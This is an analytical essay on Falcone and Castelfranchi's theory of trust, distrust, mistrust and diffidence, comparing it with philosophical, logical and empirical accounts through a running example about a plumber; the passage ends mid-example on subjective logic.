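# Rino Falcone on distrust, mistrust, lack of trust and diffidence

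## What Falcone and Castelfranchi mean by trust

Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi are Italian cognitive scientists who have worked on a general theory of trust since the late 1990s. They treat trust primarily as a state of mind in which someone wants something and holds favourable beliefs about another person, a tool or an organisation that could bring it about. The theory also covers the absence of trust, since a person may lack these favourable beliefs without holding unfavourable ones. Falcone is a physics graduate who moved into artificial intelligence and coordinates the trust research group at an institute of Italy's National Research Council, according to ISTC-CNR's profile *Rino Falcone*. Castelfranchi came from linguistics and psychology and has directed the same institute, according to the biography in Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Autonomy and Trust*.

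The model goes back to Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Principles of Trust for MAS* (1998). MAS stands for multi-agent systems, which are systems of interacting software agents. Their conference paper *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000) states the model most compactly. *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust* (2009), written with Emiliano Lorini, puts the concepts, including distrust and mistrust, into a formal logic of belief and action. The fullest version is Castelfranchi and Falcone's book *Trust Theory* (2010), which devotes a chapter to the negative side of trust.

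### The beliefs that make up trust

The 2000 paper starts with a trustor X who trusts a trustee Y. X has a goal g, which Y's action α would achieve. Without a goal, X would have nothing at stake in what Y does, so there would be no trust. X delegates to Y when X relies on Y's action as part of X's own plan, and trust is the mental counterpart of that delegation.

Suppose Anna wants her heating back by Friday and is thinking of calling Marco, a plumber. The 2000 paper lists seven beliefs, which in her case would run as follows:

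- **Competence:** Marco is able to repair this boiler.
- **Disposition:** he will actually do it, and not merely be capable of it.
- **Dependence:** Anna needs him (strong dependence), or is at least better off relying on him than not (weak dependence).
- **Fulfilment:** the heating will be on by Friday, thanks to him.
- **Willingness:** he has decided to do the job and intends to do it.
- **Persistence:** his intention is stable, so he won't drop her for a better-paid job on Thursday.
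- **Self-confidence:** Marco himself knows that he can do it. As Castelfranchi and Falcone remark, it is hard to trust someone who does not trust himself.

The last three only make sense for a trustee with a mind, and they largely spell out what "disposition" means for such a trustee. Anna can also trust the boiler, but for that she needs to believe only that it works and will go on working, not anything about its intentions. The 1998 paper covered reliance on objects and tools, and Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020), in *Trust*, a handbook chapter on perspectives in cognitive science, still hold that people can trust instruments and technologies. The trustor, however, must have goals and beliefs.

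Fulfilment is slightly odd on this list because it need not be about anyone in particular. Anna might be confident that the heating will be on by Friday without knowing who or what will see to it. The 2000 paper calls this trusting *that* something will happen, and separates it from trust *in* someone. The book adds a weaker attitude, which Castelfranchi and Falcone call passive trust. Here X expects Y to do no harm, and so doesn't need to watch Y or take precautions. Most of what follows concerns active trust, where X wants Y to do something.

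The book's stated aim is to stay close to the common usage of "trust" instead of prescribing a new one. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) provides an indirect test of how well it succeeds. The researchers had GPT-4o write one-line stories about two software engineers, half showing an attitude, such as willingness to help, and half showing its opposite. They ran the stories through GPT-J-6B, an older open language model, and took the difference between its average internal activations on the two halves as its representation of that attitude. Then they measured how close the representation of trust was to those of the concepts used in five theories of trust. The ten concepts they assigned to Castelfranchi and Falcone, including competence, willingness and dependency, were closest overall.

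That is mild support at best. It comes from a single model, Lorini is one of the authors, and the result depends heavily on which concepts they credited to which theory. For instance, the Castelfranchi list omits "expectation", although the book treats expectations as one of the two basic ingredients of trust.

### Attitude, decision and act

In the book, Castelfranchi and Falcone treat trust as a layered notion. The first layer is an attitude towards Y, made up of evaluations ("he's good") and expectations ("he'll come"). This may be followed by a decision to rely on Y, the act of relying, and the social relation that the act creates between the truster and Y. Each of these later layers presupposes the attitude, but the attitude can exist without them. For example, Anna can think very well of Marco, and so clearly trust him in one sense, but never call him, perhaps because her cousin will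 do the job for nothing.

They think that much of the disorder in the literature comes from scholars treating one layer of trust as the whole. As evidence, they cite Sandro Castaldo's survey of 72 definitions from the 1960s to the 1990s, which variously describe trust as an expectation, a belief, a willingness and an attitude. Castaldo counted how often these terms occur, but they object in their book that counting cannot show how a belief is related to a willingness, or why one author stops at belief while another starts from willingness.

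The layers also differ in how they can be measured, because an attitude comes in degrees, whereas Anna either calls Marco or she doesn't. In the 2000 paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone use this point in arguing against the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who had reserved the word "trust" for cases where a person stands to lose more from disappointment than to gain from success. They see no reason for such a cut-off, since small everyday risks also require some trust, though greater perceived risk requires more. The attitude has to reach a threshold before a person acts on it, and that threshold varies with the person and the stakes, so a favourable attitude may still be too weak.

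### The degree of trust

The 2000 paper derives the degree of trust, a number between 0 and 1, from how strongly X holds the relevant beliefs. Writing DoT for the degree of trust, DoC for the degree of credibility that X gives a belief, and τ for the task (the action α together with the goal g), the formula is:

DoT(X, Y, τ) = DoC(opportunity) × DoC(ability) × DoC(performance)

Opportunity means that circumstances will allow Y to achieve g by doing α. Ability means that Y is competent to do α. Performance means that Y will do α. If Y has a mind, this last factor is found by multiplying the credibility that Y intends to act by the credibility that Y will persist.

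Suppose Anna puts Marco's intention and his persistence at 0.95 each. Performance is then about 0.9. If she also gives 0.9 to his ability and 0.9 to the circumstances, her degree of trust is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is well below her confidence in any of the three factors. A single low factor reduces trust much further. If his ability were 0.3, the result would be 0.24, even with Marco just as keen.

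Of the seven beliefs, dependence and self-confidence have no factor of their own in the formula. The formula does have a factor for opportunity, which was not on the list. The number measures how strongly Anna believes, whether or not she has good reason to. In the paper, "faith" is the part of trust that rests on no evidence, and it raises the degree of trust just as evidence does.

A more serious difficulty is that multiplying the credibilities assumes they are independent of one another. Castelfranchi and Falcone give a reason to doubt this in the same paper, where they observe that when X trusts Y's powers, X also trusts Y to create favourable opportunities and to cope with outside problems. If Anna thinks Marco is a first-rate plumber, she will worry less about a missing spare part, because she expects him to find a way round it. Her confidence in the opportunity therefore rises and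 falls with her confidence in his ability. If the credibilities are read as probabilities, three factors of 0.9 are compatible with an overall chance of success anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how the factors are related. The formula's result of 0.73 is near the bottom of that range. The formula is therefore best taken as a systematic way of showing what the result depends on, not as a calculation accurate to two decimal places.

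### Williamson's objection

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993) that once trust in commerce can be expressed as a number, there is no reason to keep the word "trust". One of his cases, which Cohen (2014) retells in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, concerns a Norwegian shipowner who needed money to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs. He telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros and got £200,000 with no contract or paperwork. The sociologist James Coleman had presented this as a clear case of trust and then explained it as a bet. If p is the chance of repayment, G the gain and L the possible loss, a rational banker lends when p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G.

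Williamson's response was to keep the bet and throw out the trust. Hambros lent because it knew the shipowner best and had the best prospect of his future business, and to bring in trust "merely muddies the waters". He would save the word for family, friends and lovers, among whom people neither monitor one another nor keep accounts. (The 2000 paper credits his remarks to a book of 1985, but Cohen finds the central ones in the 1993 article.)

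Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that trust is more than subjective probability. They concede that if it were nothing more, Williamson would be right and the notion should be dropped. But unlike risk, which concerns an outcome, trust concerns somebody and includes a theory of that person's mind. By the same reasoning, they deny that distrust is just a low estimate of probability.

They make the point with another of Williamson's cases, a girl who is at risk of assault from the young man accompanying her. They imagine that her father, Mr Brown, is anxious and has a son at the same school as the young man. Mr Brown will ask his son about the young man's upbringing, character and morals, not about his artistic talent, the colour of his car or the probability of an assault. A theory that begins with the probability cannot explain why he asks some questions and not others. Nor can it explain why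 a promise, a training course or a friendship should change the probability. They add that someone who had only the number could do little to improve it.

Williamson's account of the loan already relies on what the bank knew about this particular shipowner, so he can hardly deny that beliefs about a person affect the calculation. An economist could accept every belief on the list as an input to p and still avoid the word "trust", but could not treat p as given. The reply shows that economists need a theory of where this probability comes from, but it is much less decisive on whether that theory has to be called a theory of trust.

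### Internal and external causes

The better argument against treating trust as only a number is that two people, or one person on two occasions, can arrive at the same number for different reasons. The 2000 paper divides these reasons into those internal to Y (ability, willingness, persistence) and external ones (opportunities, resources, interference from others).

If Anna gives 0.9 to Marco's ability, 0.9 to his turning up and only 0.5 to the spare part arriving on time, her degree of trust is about 0.41. If instead the part is in stock but Marco is unreliable, so that the 0.5 applies to his turning up, the result is the same, but she should respond differently. In the first case she can order the part from another supplier. In the second that would waste money, and she should offer Marco a bonus, get a firm promise from him or find another plumber. Castelfranchi and Falcone say more generally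 that guarantees, rules and infrastructure help when the problem is external, and that when it is internal one has to work on the trustee's motivation, competence or self-confidence.

They also claim that the decision may differ. Depending on temperament, a person might accept a risk that comes from a hard task but refuse an equal one that comes from doubts about the trustee, or the reverse. The paper illustrates this with things people say ("I completely trust him but he cannot succeed") and reports no experiment. The claim is plausible, but it creates a problem for the formula, because anyone who compared only the final product with a threshold would have to treat Anna's two cases alike. She must therefore consider the separate factors when she decides. Otherwise, the degree of trust loses the same information that Williamson's probability was supposed to lack.

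Internal and external trust can also substitute for each other. In a safe, well-regulated market, X can deal with a trader X hardly knows, and with a very reliable partner, X can accept a riskier setting. For Castelfranchi and Falcone, someone who relies on a contract or surveillance is still trusting, but trusts the circumstances more and the partner less. Cohen, by contrast, holds that to trust is to rely on another's commitment, so whoever insists on an enforceable contract is to that extent not trusting. Castelfranchi and Falcone's usage is wider, so they have to specify each time what X's trust rests on.

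Falcone, Colì and colleagues (2020) applied this division in *All We Need Is Trust*, a survey of 4,260 Italians in the second week of March 2020, as Covid-19 spread through the country. They asked separately about the competence of the public authorities, their intentions, and whether other citizens would obey the rules, which is an external condition. About 79% thought the authorities competent to choose the right measures, and 75% expressed high or extreme trust in their handling of the emergency, although trust in institutions is usually low in Italy. Most of the remaining quarter were non-committal (17.7% of the sample) rather than distrustful (7.3%). Participants recruited one another and nearly three quarters had a degree, so the percentages cannot be generalized to Italy as a whole.

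## Lack of trust, distrust and mistrust

Castelfranchi and Falcone's account of the negative side of trust is based on the difference between lacking a positive belief about someone and having a negative one. Suppose Anna found Marco's number on a card in the hallway and has no idea whether he can repair a boiler. She believes neither that he can nor that he can't. If he had flooded her neighbour's kitchen, she might believe that he can't.

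### Three notions and a shifting vocabulary

Lack of trust is the broadest of the three notions. If trust consists of favourable beliefs, as in the 2000 model, anyone missing one of these beliefs lacks trust, whatever they believe instead.

*A Logical Framework for Trust-Related Emotions* (Bonnefon, Longin and Nguyen, 2009) takes its definition of distrust from the chapter that Castelfranchi and Falcone wrote with Lorini. On that definition, X distrusts Y when X wants some result and believes either that Y can't bring it about, or that Y can but doesn't intend to. Everyone who distrusts therefore lacks trust, but it is possible to lack trust without distrusting anyone, as Anna does with her card from the hallway.

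*Trust Theory* discusses mistrust under the heading "Mistrust as a Negative Evaluation". Mistrust will often accompany distrust, because someone who believes that a plumber can't repair boilers thinks badly of him as a plumber. But distrust can also occur without mistrust. If Marco has promised to work for a hospital on Friday, Anna may believe that he doesn't intend to do what she needs. That belief is enough for distrust on the 2009 definition, even if she thinks no less of him.

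The wording changes from work to work, so readers can't assume that "distrust" means the same thing in each. In the 2000 paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone used the phrase "distrust or mistrust" and explained both terms as diffidence, suspicion and negative evaluation. They also used "lack of trust" for any shortfall someone might want to remedy, including one due to bad circumstances. By 2009, Castelfranchi and colleagues were formalizing distrust, mistrust and lack of trust as separate concepts. In the book, Castelfranchi and Falcone give lack of trust and mistrust a heading each, but their heading for distrust is "Distrust as Not Giving Credit", which sounds more like withholding something than holding a negative belief.

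### Not simply a matter of degree

The first section heading of the book's chapter on the subject describes the path from lack of trust to diffidence as "not simply a matter of degree". One argument for this comes from the structure of belief. Anna can believe that Marco can repair the boiler, believe that he cannot, or believe neither. If she believes neither, she has no confidence in him to lose, so she can reach the negative belief only by forming a new one, and for that she needs some reason to think him incompetent.

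A scale from 0 to 1 doesn't show this difference. Paolo, who manages the building next door to Anna's, has seen Marco repair twenty boilers of the same make, ten of which broke down again within a week. He and Anna both put Marco's chance of success at 0.5. If both also give 0.9 to his turning up and 0.9 to the circumstances, the degree-of-trust formula yields about 0.41 for each of them. But Anna should ask around for evidence before she decides, while Paolo already has such evidence and should probably look for another plumber.

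Castelfranchi and Falcone make the problem worse in their 2000 paper by using a belief's credibility to express both the probability of the fact and the trustor's trust in the belief. A low value for ability could then mean either that X is confident Marco is bad at his job or that X has little confidence in any opinion about him.

A defender of probability has a good answer, which is to keep track of the weight of evidence as well as the estimate. Suppose that Anna and Paolo each treat Marco's long-run success rate as an unknown quantity. Anna regards every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Paolo began the same way and then updated on the twenty repairs. Standard probability theory gives these results:

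| | Anna | Paolo |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | none | 10 good repairs, 10 failures |
| Estimated chance of success | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability that the success rate is below 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Estimated chance after five more good repairs | 0.86 | 0.59 |

The model easily separates the two of them. It also reproduces the three-way division if we add a rule that X distrusts Y's ability when X is at least 95% sure that it falls short of what the job requires, and trusts it when X is at least 95% sure that it doesn't. If the job requires a success rate of 0.7, Paolo distrusts Marco, while Anna neither trusts nor distrusts him.

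So the argument works against a single number, including Castelfranchi and Falcone's own degree of trust, but not against probability as such. They could reply that probabilities alone don't set the cut-offs, which also depend on the trustor's goal. Marco has repaired ten boilers, so he can do the job, but Paolo's record shows that he isn't dependable enough for someone who needs heating in January. The model would also need separate estimates for ability and willingness. With these additions, it would include most of the beliefs listed in the 2000 paper, each with a distribution attached, and it isn't clear that much disagreement would remain.

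### The formal definition of distrust

Bonnefon and colleagues wrote the definition of distrust in a logic of belief, preference and time. With X as trustor, Y as trustee, α as the action and g as the goal, it runs:

Distrust = Goal(g) and [ Bel(not After(α, g)) or ( Possible(After(α, g)) and Bel(not Intend(α)) ) ]

Goal(g) means that X wants g, and Bel means that X believes what is in the brackets. After(α, g) means that g results from Y doing α. Intend(α) means that Y intends to do α. Possible(p) means that X does not believe that p is false. The first alternative is supposed to cover the trustee who can't, and the second the trustee who can but won't.

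Their definition of trust has five parts:

Trust = Goal(g) and Bel(After(α, g)) and Bel(Capable(α)) and Bel(Intend(α)) and Agreed(α)

The last part, an open agreement between X and Y that Y will do α, is their own addition to Castelfranchi and Falcone's conditions. They justify it with the example of a robber who wants to steal something from the second floor of a mansion while a nurse is on the first. He wants her to stay there and believes that she can and intends to, but they are reluctant to say that he trusts her to stay, because she has not agreed to.

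It takes only a few steps to show that trust and distrust exclude each other:

1. Suppose Anna trusts Marco. Then she believes that his repair will get the heating on, and that he intends to do it.
2. An axiom of the logic rules out contradictory beliefs: whoever believes a statement does not also believe its negation.
3. So Anna does not believe that his repair will fail to get the heating on, and the first alternative for distrust is false.
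4. Nor does she believe that he doesn't intend to do it, which makes the second alternative false as well.
5. Distrust needs one of the two, so Anna does not distrust Marco.

However, she does not have to do either, because under the axiom she cannot believe both a statement and its negation, but she can hold neither belief. If she wants the heating on and has no view of Marco's skill or intentions, she lacks both the positive beliefs required for trust and the negative beliefs required for distrust. The robber is in the same middle region for a different reason, since he has all the favourable beliefs and lacks only the agreement. A person with no goal at stake is also in this region.

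### Where the formula misses inability

Bonnefon and colleagues read "Bel(not After(α, g))" as the belief that Y lacks the capacity to do α, but their own definitions give it another meaning. After(α, g) is short for "if Y is just about to do α, then g will hold at the next instant". This is the "if" of elementary logic, so the statement is true whenever Y is not about to do α. If X believes the statement is false, X therefore believes that Y is about to do α and that g will not follow.

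Their example is a boss who thinks that a new employee is unable to prepare a report. Suppose the employee is keen to do it, but the boss is sure that he won't even manage to open the accounts, so no preparing will take place. Then, for the boss, After(α, g) is trivially true, and the first alternative fails. The second fails too, because the boss believes the employee intends to prepare the report. By the formula, the boss does not distrust him. He doesn't trust him either, so a clear case of distrust in someone's ability falls in the same region as Anna's ignorance.

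The same definitions also make Capable(α) true only when Y is just about to do α, so a skilled plumber counts as incapable of plumbing while asleep. "Possible(After(α, g))" is by definition the denial of the first alternative, so it is redundant in the second. The whole definition therefore reduces to X wanting g and believing either that Y will act without success or that Y doesn't intend to act.

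The problem arises because each history in their model of time is a single line containing only what happens, not what Y could have done. A logic with branching courses of events could define ability as the existence of some course on which Y does α and g follows, and distrust in Y's ability as the belief that no such course exists. The proof that trust and distrust exclude each other would still hold, since it depends only on each negative belief contradicting a belief that trust requires. The problem does not affect the definition in words.

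### Distrust without a commitment

The definition in words also has a problem, because it counts too many cases as distrust. In *Trust and Distrust*, the philosopher D'Cruz recounts an example from Katherine Hawley, who does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday. If she would like some and believes that they don't intend to buy it, her case satisfies the 2009 definition. But Hawley thinks it would be wrong, even offensive, to say that she distrusts them in this respect, because they never committed to buying any. On her account, X distrusts Y over some action when X thinks that Y is committed to it but doesn't count on Y to follow through.

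This looks right about the champagne and about Marco's Friday at the hospital. It also reveals an asymmetry in the work of Bonnefon and colleagues, who made an agreement necessary for trust but not for distrust. Requiring an agreement for both would handle both examples.

Hawley's account has difficulties elsewhere. D'Cruz imagines a nephew, fresh from law school, who is committed to representing you in a difficult case, but you turn him down because you think he is too inexperienced. You don't doubt his commitment, so it is unclear how Hawley should classify your attitude. A definition that mentions inability counts it as distrust. D'Cruz thinks the answer depends on details such as whether the nephew ought to have known his limits.

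His other case is a financier who has bought insurance on other people's loans and will profit if the borrowers default. The financier believes that they are committed to repaying, and doesn't rely on them to do it. It seems odd to call this distrust, since he hopes they will default. The requirement that X must want the result is useful here, because it keeps the 2009 definition from applying to the financier, who doesn't want repayment.

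### Do we distrust people or people for a task?

Most philosophers agree with Castelfranchi and Falcone that it is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone. In the usual terms, trust and distrust are contraries, which cannot both hold but can both be absent. They are not contradictories, because one of those must always hold. D'Cruz gives the example of his colleagues, whom he neither trusts nor distrusts as financial planners.

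Paul Faulkner objects that there is a middle region between trust and distrust only if we think of trust as a three-place relation, in which X trusts Y to do something. Then trust may be lacking merely because X isn't relying on Y for anything. But if trust is a general attitude of X towards Y, he argues, losing it leaves distrust. D'Cruz replies that this applies at most to losing trust, not to people who never had a view. He adds that even lost trust can give way to agnosticism. If you learn that someone with a spotless record had no feasible option except to be reliable, you lose your old reason for trusting her but don't gain a reason to think badly of her.

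Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton observe that we don't speak of distrusting someone *to do* something: "We simply distrust, or mistrust, a person." If they are right, the 2009 definition, which ties distrust to one action and one goal, doesn't describe what people ordinarily mean by the word.

D'Cruz accepts part of this and proposes a compromise, on which X distrusts Y in some domain of interaction. He also explains why distrust tends to spread beyond its domain. If I distrust you with the wiring in my house, it is probably because you offered to do it and I suspect you don't know the limits of your competence. Then I can't rely on you to tell me whether you are any good at plumbing. Doubts about someone's goodwill spread to even more domains.

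Castelfranchi and Falcone can also give this explanation. Anna might begin with a belief about one task, infer that Marco misjudges his own abilities, and apply that to the next task he offers to do. Her distrust would still consist of beliefs about particular tasks, but one unfavourable belief about Marco would support many of them. It is harder for them to explain the patient who distrusts a doctor as generally inattentive, or too friendly with drug companies, without expecting any particular failure. "Mistrust", which in the book means a negative evaluation, seems to fit this patient better than "distrust" in the 2009 chapter's sense.

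### Untrust, and mistrust of one's own beliefs

In computer science, Marsh and Dibben introduced a fourth word, "untrust". As *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics* (2026) summarizes their scheme, untrust is trust that is positive but insufficient. This is closer to what *Trust Theory* calls insufficient trust than to a mere lack of trust. Marsh and Dibben define distrust as the expectation that the other will act against one's interests, so it does not apply to a plumber who means well but is incompetent. They reserve "mistrust" for a change in the relationship, such as the one that follows a betrayal.

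The 2026 paper gives trust and distrust separate numbers, so untrust can be divided into two kinds. In "ignorant" untrust both numbers are low, and in "confusional" untrust both are fairly high. If Anna and Paolo each leaned very slightly in Marco's favour, she would be in the first state and he in the second. This is another way of passing the 0.5 test, but it classifies Paolo as torn, whereas the rule with the 95% cut-off classified him as distrustful. Which description fits depends on whether his ten good repairs still matter, given what he needs.

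In *A Logic of Negative Trust*, which deals with messages, Primiero distinguishes distrust from mistrust quite differently. Suppose Anna has written in her diary that Marco is coming on Thursday, and he writes to her that he is coming on Friday. If she keeps the diary entry and rejects the message, she distrusts the message. If she accepts the message and deletes the entry, she *mistrusts* the entry, which is her own earlier information. In his system, rank can determine which she does. Someone at the top of a hierarchy rejects conflicting messages, and someone who receives one from a superior corrects her own records.

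If distrust is treated as negative trust, then Anna trusts Carol whenever Anna does not trust Bob and Bob does not trust Carol. One of his aims is to avoid this absurd result. But his rules do not allow for lack of trust due to ignorance. Anna may trust any message that is consistent with what she already believes, so the less she knows, the more she can accept.

### Can trust and distrust coexist?

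Psychologists and management researchers often go further than the philosophers and hold that a person can trust and distrust the same party at once. Chen, Balabanis and Qin (2025), in *Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust*, reviewed 99 studies, mostly of consumers, and concluded that distrust is an independent phenomenon and not merely the absence of trust. They found that only four (6%) of the empirical marketing papers that define distrust treat it as the opposite of trust on a single scale. They define distrust as "confident negative expectations about another's conduct", a phrase from the organizational researcher Roy Lewicki and his co-authors. They consider mistrust milder, a sustained doubt that is not outright negative.

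Their best-known kind of example is a fast-fashion retailer whose customers praised its clothes and condemned its labour practices. The customers trust the company to make stylish clothes but distrust it when it comes to treating workers decently. This is consistent with the proof above, which rules out only simultaneous trust and distrust about the same action and goal.

Chen and colleagues also claim that trust and distrust are statistically independent. They cite six studies in which questionnaire answers about trust and distrust fell into separate groups, and a twin study in which genes explained about 30% of the variation in trust and none in distrust. These findings count against a single scale, but independence is a stronger claim, and one of their own sources is hard to reconcile with it. Saunders and colleagues, using interviews and card-sorting, found that people expressed trust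 as hope, faith and confidence, and distrust as fear, scepticism and cynicism, but seldom expressed both together. If trust and distrust were independent, the combination should have been fairly common.

Even so, measuring trust and distrust separately has the practical advantage of distinguishing people who would get the same score on a single scale. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023), which uses "mistrust" as a synonym for "distrust", describes a twelve-item trust checklist that places trust and distrust on one dimension. Five of the items concern distrust. Anna and Paolo could easily get the same middling score on it, Anna because she has no opinion on any item and Paolo because he agrees with favourable and unfavourable items alike.

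## Diffidence, doubt and implicit trust

In everyday English "diffidence" means shyness, but Castelfranchi and Falcone use it to mean wariness or suspicion of someone, like the Italian *diffidenza*. Thomas Hobbes used the word in this older English sense, for what *The Topology of Communities of Trust* describes as the generalized distrust of the state of nature, in which no one can reasonably trust anyone. People in that condition would be wary of a stranger even if they knew nothing bad about him.

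In their 2000 paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone use "diffidence" in two ways. When they use it to explain distrust, it sounds like a settled judgment. But they also group "some diffidence" with prudence and an awareness of one's own ignorance, and call all three useful. The book's chapter title puts diffidence next to doubts and lists mistrust separately.

The second use fits better with how they expect diffident people to behave. They write that an overly diffident person keeps looking for more proof and checks on the trustee too often. A person with a settled negative belief wouldn't bother. If Anna is sure that Marco can't repair boilers, she will call another plumber rather than ask for his references or watch him work. So diffidence is probably a doubt that leans towards a negative belief. Anna hasn't made up her mind about Marco, but she is looking for signs that he will let her down,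 and she might still hire him. This is a reconstruction from their usage, since Castelfranchi and colleagues don't list diffidence among the concepts that their 2009 chapter formalizes.

### Hope and fear

The book has a section on "Trust and Fear", and Castelfranchi (2006), in *Why We Need a Non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, had already linked trust to uncertainty and risk-taking, adding "fear and hope" in brackets. Bonnefon and colleagues define the two emotions in the same logic as trust and distrust:

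Hope(g) = Goal(g) and Possible(Future(g))

Fear(not g) = Goal(g) and Possible(Future(not g))

Anna hopes for heating if she wants it and doesn't rule out that she will have it. She fears being without it if she wants it and doesn't rule out that she will be without it. From these definitions, they prove that trust implies hope and that distrust in someone's ability implies fear.

The second result is weaker than it seems, because "Future" in their logic includes the present moment. Anna knows her heating is off now, so she meets the definition of fear even if she trusts Marco completely.

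The definitions are more useful if the goal has a deadline, such as Friday. If Anna trusts Marco, she believes that he will do the repair and that it will work, so she has hope without fear. If she has no idea what will happen, she has both hope and fear. If she believes that he will try and fail, she has fear without hope. (If she only believes that he doesn't intend to come, she may still hope that her cousin will fix the boiler.) We therefore can't tell from Anna's fear alone whether she distrusts Marco or merely lacks trust in him; we also need to know whether she still has any hope.

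The first of these cases is too simple because it treats belief as certainty. Castelfranchi and Falcone insist that trust is never certainty and that the trustor always accepts some chance of failure. Someone whose degree of trust is 0.73 therefore still has some reason to fear failure.

### Relief and disappointment

Bonnefon and colleagues also ran an experiment on what people feel once the outcome is known. In an online survey, 100 people (70% answering in Vietnamese, the rest in French) read eight short stories. In each, Mr Boss needs a financial report before a meeting the next morning and asks Mr Support to prepare it. The stories varied in whether Mr Boss believes Mr Support intends to prepare the report, whether he believes Mr Support can, and whether the report is on his desk the next day. Participants rated how strongly Mr Boss would feel each of seven emotions on a six-point scale.

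The researchers counted a story as trust if Mr Boss held both favourable beliefs, and as distrust in the other three combinations. When the report arrived, participants expected more relief after distrust (an average of 3.6) than after trust (2.8). When it didn't, they expected more disappointment after trust (4.6) than after distrust (3.2). Satisfaction depended almost entirely on the outcome, averaging 4.9 after trust and 4.6 after distrust when the report arrived.

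These differences are in the predicted direction, since the definitions treat relief as success after fear and disappointment as failure after hope. Ratings near 1 were common where an emotion made no sense, such as disappointment at a report that had arrived. The relief rating of 2.8 after trust is well above that, which suggests that participants thought Mr Boss had worried a little even about a man he trusted. The disappointment rating of 3.2 after distrust suggests that they thought he still had some hope, since he had asked Mr Support to do the job.

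The study can't show how distrust differs from lack of trust, because in every distrust story Mr Boss had a negative belief about Mr Support. He believed that Mr Support was unable to prepare the report, did not intend to, or both. No story described a Mr Boss who had never worked with Mr Support and had no opinion of him, though one would be easy to add. By the definitions, this Mr Boss would both hope and fear, so he should be about as relieved by success as if he had distrusted Mr Support, and about as disappointed by failure as if he had trusted him.

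The averages for distrust also combine inability with unwillingness, so they don't show whether people react differently to the two. Participants judged what a fictional manager would feel, so their answers are evidence about how people understand these emotions, not about the emotions themselves. The experiment tested the predictions about satisfaction, relief and disappointment, but not the claim that distrust implies fear.

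### Relying without thinking about it

So far, Anna has always asked herself whether she can count on someone. In everyday life, people often rely on others without asking this. Anna takes the bus to work every morning and has never wondered whether the driver is sober. This is implicit trust, in which the trustor relies on someone without having formed explicit beliefs about them. In the introduction to *Trust Theory*, Castelfranchi and Falcone describe some forms of implicit trust as routine, mindless and automated, and others as merely felt. Implicit trust that holds as long as the trustor has no reason to doubt is called trust by default.

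Suppose the bus mounts the kerb one morning and Anna begins to wonder whether the driver is fit to drive. If she sees that he was avoiding a cyclist, she may decide that he is rather good at his job and so trust him explicitly. If he smells of alcohol, she will distrust him and get off. If she learns nothing more, she may stay on but grip the rail and watch the road, which illustrates diffidence fairly well. In that case the driver has done nothing else wrong, but the absence of bad signs is no longer enough for her.

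*Socio-inspired ICT* (2013) quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who calls trust a peculiar belief "predicated not on evidence but on the lack of contrary evidence", which he says makes it vulnerable to deliberate destruction. A false rumour about drunk drivers could do the same to Anna's trust as the kerb did. Gambetta still thinks it can be rational to start from trust. He argues that if people learn from and imitate one another, sustained distrust can only lead to more distrust, and trust can't do worse than that even if it is always misplaced. This seems right about the level of trust in a society, but not about the losses of the people who trust. Gambetta concedes that when the risk seems high, no one wants to be the first to trust.

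A "lack of contrary evidence" could also describe someone who wouldn't notice such evidence. *Trust in Future IT Environments* summarizes the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's idea of "zones of default trust", where people, by contrast, know what is normal and what is out of place. Anna can read her book on the bus because she knows how a bus usually moves and would look up if it moved differently.

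Her trust also differs from what the 2000 paper calls faith. Hundreds of uneventful journeys have given Anna good grounds for relying on the driver, even though she isn't looking for evidence. In a footnote to that paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone allow that rational trust can come from repeated experience and association, without an explicit understanding of how the result comes about.

### Is it still trust?

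Implicit trust is awkward for the 2000 paper's theory that trust consists of beliefs. Taken literally, the theory would mean that Anna merely lacks trust in the bus driver, just as she lacks trust in Marco when all she has is his card from the hallway, even though she relies on the driver every day without hesitation and has never called Marco.

Castelfranchi and Falcone answer in the book that the explicit model is only the prototype, an ideal case useful for analysis. They say that in implicit trust the same components are present only potentially, or in a tacit, procedural form, but serve the same functions.

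"Potentially" is too broad on its own, because Anna could potentially form a good opinion of Marco as well. The reference to functions is more helpful. On the bus, Anna behaves as if she believed the driver was competent. She gets on, doesn't watch him and would be astonished by a crash. She doesn't behave in any comparable way towards Marco. Reliance alone isn't enough for implicit trust either. A passenger who takes the same bus only because there is no other way to get to hospital, and who would not be surprised by a crash, relies on the driver without trusting him even implicitly.

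In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) draws on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to describe the most basic form of trust as a stance that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs for or against empirical claims. On this view, it would be a mistake to treat trust without beliefs as a reduced version of full trust. Her disagreement with Castelfranchi and Falcone may be smaller than it seems, however, since they call the implicit components "primitive forerunners" of the explicit ones. They start from explicit trust because it is easier to analyse, which is compatible with implicit trust coming first in a person's life.

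The logic of Bonnefon and colleagues can't represent implicit trust. One of its axioms is that anyone who doesn't believe something also believes that they don't believe it. If Anna has no belief that the driver is sober, it follows that she believes she has none, as though she had already asked herself. The logic therefore can't distinguish doubt from never having wondered, so it can't represent how Anna starts to doubt when the bus hits the kerb. To do that, it would need a way to mark which questions a person has considered.

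### Trust on credit

Once the question is explicit, the trustor usually has some evidence but much is still unknown, and the trustor has to decide how to treat the unknown part. The book discusses this under "Trust on Credit: The Game of Ignorance". In their 2020 handbook chapter, Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust "a way to exploit ignorance".

Subjective logic, a framework from computer science, is a convenient way to quantify this. It divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1 (*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, 2026). Suppose Anna's belief that Marco will do the job well is 0.4, her disbelief is 0.1 and her uncertainty is 0.5. Suppose also that she needs at least 0.6 before she will delegate the repair to him.

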